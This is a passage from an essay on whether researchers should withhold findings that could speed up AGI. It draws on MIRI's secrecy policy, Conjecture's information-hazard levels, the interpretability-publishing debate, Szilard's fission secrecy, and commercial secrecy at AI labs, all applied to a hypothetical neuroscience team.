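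His other main reason was that secrecy would help MIRI's researchers think more freely. They had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through, and reported doing this less at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions confidential. Under the new policy, they could explore an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to share. Any laboratory that separates internal discussion from publication can get this benefit, even if it ends up publishing nearly everything.

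Soares expected MIRI's withholding policy to make it harder to recruit people, get scientific feedback from outsiders and persuade donors that its work was worth supporting. He considered these drawbacks substantial but still expected the policy to speed up research significantly on balance.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and he had lost hope partly because progress was slow. This is some evidence against his prediction of a speed-up, but nobody ran the same project in the open, and MIRI did not assess how secrecy had affected it.

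Outsiders can't assess withheld research either. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that for some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried, what failed or why. Another group could therefore spend years on the same approach. Donors can't tell whether an organisation is silent because its work is hazardous. One critic listed other possible explanations, including that the organisation has produced nothing worth publishing and that its staff enjoy believing they have exciting secrets.

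In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader suggested that even if MIRI couldn't describe a dangerous project, it could report what class of project it was, how many hours went into it and whether it was still running. A MIRI employee, giving his own opinion, replied that fear of speeding up AI was not the reason for the missing lists of outputs and budgets. He said MIRI wants the freedom to try odd things without justifying each one in full. The exchange shows how readily outsiders will attribute any gap in the record to secrecy once an organisation has a policy of it.

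The same employee saw clear successes in MIRI's earlier theoretical research, much of which it published, and in a recent book for the public. He thought a large research push around 2020 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Published work has more ways to succeed, because other people can only build on work they have seen, so the comparison is weaker evidence for openness than it seems.

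In 2018, explaining MIRI's thinking was no longer a priority for Soares. But according to *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, MIRI now puts policy and public communication ahead of research, because its leaders lost hope in a timely technical solution and found the public more receptive than they expected.

### A year on a MIRI team

Secrecy also affected people inside MIRI. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes a small team that Kwa joined there in September 2022 to study how a very capable mind would pursue its goals. Soares advised the team for about one week in every six but kept most of his detailed ideas from it, because they were close to ideas for making AI more capable. He thought the team was so unlikely to succeed that the risk of sharing his ideas outweighed the benefit.

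As Kwa understood the rule, members could not share Soares's ideas outside the team without his approval. Because the project's purpose was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, members would have had to work out which of their ideas came from his before telling an outsider anything. Kwa says this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares later said that members were meant to follow the judgement of Vivek Hebbar, one of the team, about what to keep private, and that perhaps not everyone had been told this. At least one member had therefore been working under a stricter rule than the one Soares says he set.

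*Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* proposes a similar rule for the whole field: people should keep what they are told secret if the person who told them thinks it would be dangerous to spread. It acknowledges a problem like Kwa's. A researcher who hears a secret may drift towards it in her own work, rediscover it, and sincerely believe that she is now free to publish it.

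When Kwa's team finally described its work to Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher outside the project, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to lead to easy discoveries. Besides secrecy, Kwa blames inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and poor communication.

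Soares has said in his own defence that he was never confident his ideas would speed up AI. He thought only that they might, and most ideas fail. But withholding them was nearly certain to have drawbacks, while sharing them would have caused harm only through a chain of unlikely events.

Kwa would have preferred to work openly until the team produced something impressive and then go private, since he doubted that a breakthrough would come all at once. This plan suits research that advances by visible steps. But if Byrnes is right that a theory of the cortex may do nothing useful until its last essential part is in place, the impressive result might come too late to serve as a warning.

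### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, tried to write rules that an ordinary employee could follow. In 2022 it published its *Information Hazard Policy* after asking outsiders, including Byrnes, to comment on a draft. The policy covers information that could speed up AGI and is based on a simple calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is only 21%, and even at 99% each it is 74%.

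| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it up |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals | Every member of the project and a coordinator must agree before it becomes private |
| Private | Members of selected groups | Every member must agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve, before it becomes public |
| Public | Anyone | Already open |

Every secret or private project has a list of who knows about it. By default, people discuss these projects aloud and write down as little as possible. The coordinator, who is also the head of the company, knows every secret. Anyone who leaks one on purpose loses their job, however senior they are. Employees who are asked whether they are hiding something should say that they follow a secrecy policy and explain why. The mouse team's note about its unreleased recordings would serve the same purpose.

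The rules make secrecy easier to start than to end. Any new project that could conceivably advance AI begins as secret, and the coordinator needs a reason to refuse a request for secrecy. Opening a project up requires unanimous agreement. If a ten-member project should be private instead of secret, and each member has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, it stays secret 65% of the time. One commenter pointed out that unanimity also gets harder to reach as more people learn the secret, which is when keeping it matters least.

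Another commenter expected projects to finish months late because nobody could get the coordinator's attention. A third objected that the document mostly explains what to do with dangerous information and hardly explains how to recognise it. It gives five examples and otherwise leaves employees to use their own judgement. Conjecture planned to write better guidelines after some months and to review the policy every quarter. A reader asked for a public update after six months but noted that the policy itself might make one difficult.

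Conjecture also took the emotional strain of secrecy seriously. Many of its employees were young immigrants who mostly socialised with colleagues, and colleagues mostly talk about work. Conjecture thought lonely or stressed people would be more likely to leak information, and two staff members volunteered as confidants. Students in a small university laboratory may be in a similar position.

### The dispute over interpretability

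In 2023, safety researchers argued over whether to keep publishing interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks. Soares supported the research but thought people should stop doing it in the open once they understood networks well enough to make them much more capable. He also thought it far more important that people working directly on capabilities stop publishing.

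Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that no single rule would suit every result. They recommended publishing a result widely if it had little potential to make AI more capable, and showing riskier results to a few trusted people and organisations first. This is close to what the mouse team plans to do. But their advice was for a whole field, and nobody had the job of keeping a list of trusted readers, settling disagreements or checking whether authors had asked anyone.

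Researchers mostly continued to publish. In 2024, Anthropic described millions of features it had found inside one of its commercial models, and Google DeepMind released a large set of interpretability tools for its open models. The worry may still be justified, since outsiders can't see whether a company has used a finding to improve its models. The two papers that built on induction heads remain the best-known examples of interpretability findings being used this way.

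By October 2023, some people thought this caution had become harmful. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* argued that almost anything can be described as speeding up AI, and that people in the field had become afraid to do anything. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats every speed-up as a reason to stop, however small. A researcher who estimates that her finding would speed up AI by a few hours has a reason to ignore that effect.

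One researcher funded by MIRI avoids most of these decisions by not pursuing work she thinks would increase the danger, so she can publish nearly everything she finishes. This approach would not have helped the mouse team, whose figure was a by-product.

### Szilard and the fission papers

The physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons for years before anyone knew how to make one. He thought of the chain reaction in 1933, and in 1936 he assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. When news of uranium fission spread in January 1939, physicists immediately wanted to know whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons. If it released enough, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and a bomb might be possible.

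Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February to suggest that they might have to withhold such results. In March, two teams at Columbia University in New York, one including Szilard and the other Enrico Fermi, found the neutrons. Fermi disliked secrecy, but both teams sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review* and asked it to delay publication. Joliot's group had also found the neutrons, and published on 18 March.

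Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider agreement by telegram, and British physicists were willing to cooperate. Joliot refused, replying that the proposal was reasonable but came too late because the American press had already reported related work. To the French, the request also came from competitors who had just run the same experiment. The Columbia papers came out in April. A week later the French published their estimate that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons, which was too high but suggested a chain reaction was possible. Within days, German physicists wrote to their government about uranium, two of them specifically about explosives.

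This was an example of the unilateralist's curse, although Joliot had reasons to publish besides optimism. Keeping fission results secret required every leading group to agree, so any one group could end the secrecy. By the end of 1939, physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on fission.

Szilard had more success in 1940, with narrower requests. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found the absorption low enough for use in a reactor. Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish the measurement. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in January 1941 and got a value that was much too high, probably because of impurities. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from one plant in Norway. Historians disagree about how much withholding the measurement mattered. Other German physicists suspected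 that impurities had affected Bothe's result, and the army may have rejected pure graphite because of its cost.

Like the figure in the mouse study, the graphite measurement could only be found by experiment, so a rival had to repeat the experiment and get it right. Szilard's earlier attempt to hide the existence of the neutrons failed partly because every good laboratory was already looking for them.

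Physicists also found a way to delay publication while preserving authors' credit. In 1940, Gregory Breit organised a committee to which American journals sent papers on fission. If it held a paper back, the published version would eventually carry the date the journal had received it, so the authors could still claim to have been first. Louis Turner's paper on getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium was held from 1940 until 1946. This is a counterexample to a rule of thumb in *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, that the only stable numbers of people who can know a secret are zero, one and everyone. But the war, the small size of the profession and the small number of journals made the committee's work easier. The committee also started late, after *Physical Review* had published the discovery of element 93, an important step towards plutonium, that June and British physicists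 had protested.

A modern team can protect its claim to a discovery without a committee. In October 1939, after war began, Joliot's group left a sealed account of its reactor ideas with the French Academy of Sciences. The mouse team could post a hash, a short code calculated from the file containing its figure. The hash would reveal nothing about the figure, but the team could later use it to prove that it had the figure on that date.

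The lack of publications also revealed information. Early in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals for reactions to his own work on fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies in Britain had already sent warnings, but Flerov had reached the right conclusion from published journals. If a well-known theorist of the cortex stopped publishing just after an exciting talk, her colleagues might draw a similar conclusion. The risk is much lower for the mouse team, since it would still publish a full paper on the relay and few people would notice that one figure was missing.

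### Secrecy at AI companies

AI companies now withhold far more than safety researchers do, and for different reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size and design, as well as the computing power, data and method used to train it. OpenAI cited both competition and safety. Readers could not tell how much each reason mattered, because a company worried only about its rivals would have left out the same things.

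Google DeepMind also became more restrictive about publishing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers found it harder to publish results that made Google's Gemini models look bad compared with rivals. Such restrictions may slow competitors, but they also hide faults that outsiders would want to know about, which restrictions designed for safety would not do.

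Commercial secrets don't always last long. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the method private. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model of similar ability and explained how it had trained it. OpenAI's head of research said DeepSeek had independently found some of the same core ideas. Knowing that such training worked was probably a valuable hint in itself, the kind of hazard Bostrom illustrated with the fission bomb. A company that demonstrated an impressive brain-like system would give its rivals a similar hint, even if it published nothing about the algorithm.

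Commercial secrecy might at least slow progress toward AGI. Chollet claims that closed laboratories have already delayed it by years. But companies can read everything that university neuroscientists publish, while secrecy keeps the neuroscientists from seeing what companies do with it. The mouse team's most uncertain input was the chance that somebody in AI would adopt its rule, and the people best placed to know have a commercial reason not to disclose it.

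In universities, too, a team's secrecy can benefit its rivals. If one of the two larger groups recording from the same cortical area urged the mouse team to withhold the rule and then published it first, the team would lose the credit and the world would gain almost no time. The team should ask whether anyone who advises it to withhold the rule will do the same. Szilard's request was credible partly because his own paper was already on hold at the journal.

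### Whether pacing AI would reach a small laboratory

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed with the general aim and promised to do the same.

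None of this would directly affect a university group testing new learning rules on a few graphics cards. The group has no powerful model for an evaluator to inspect, and it doesn't take part in agreements between companies. An international agreement could cover it in principle, but governments could monitor large data centres much more easily than toy models. If Byrnes is right about how little computing power a brain-like AGI needs, pacing of this kind would miss the research that worries him most.

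Slowing the largest companies could make neuroscience findings slightly more hazardous. The mouse paper's estimated speed-up was about a day and a half for somebody who gave brain-like AGI a one-in-five chance of arriving first. If a slowdown raised that chance to two in five, the estimate would double to about three days. Some researchers and investors might also move to approaches that the slowdown didn't cover. A slowdown would still give safety researchers far more than three days, so the added hazard is not a reason to oppose pacing. But somebody who supports pacing because of brain-like AGI would need a second policy for small laboratories.

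Breit's committee reached small groups through the journals, but a neuroscientist can now post a preprint within days, before any journal sees it. bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, screens submissions for material that might endanger health or biosecurity. It could add a question about AI, but its screeners would struggle to recognise an important learning rule, and flagging one would draw attention to it. A funder can act earlier and more quietly. It could require the laboratory, as a condition of a grant, to consult one named outsider before posting cortical recordings made while an animal learns, and it could pay that person to reply within a week.
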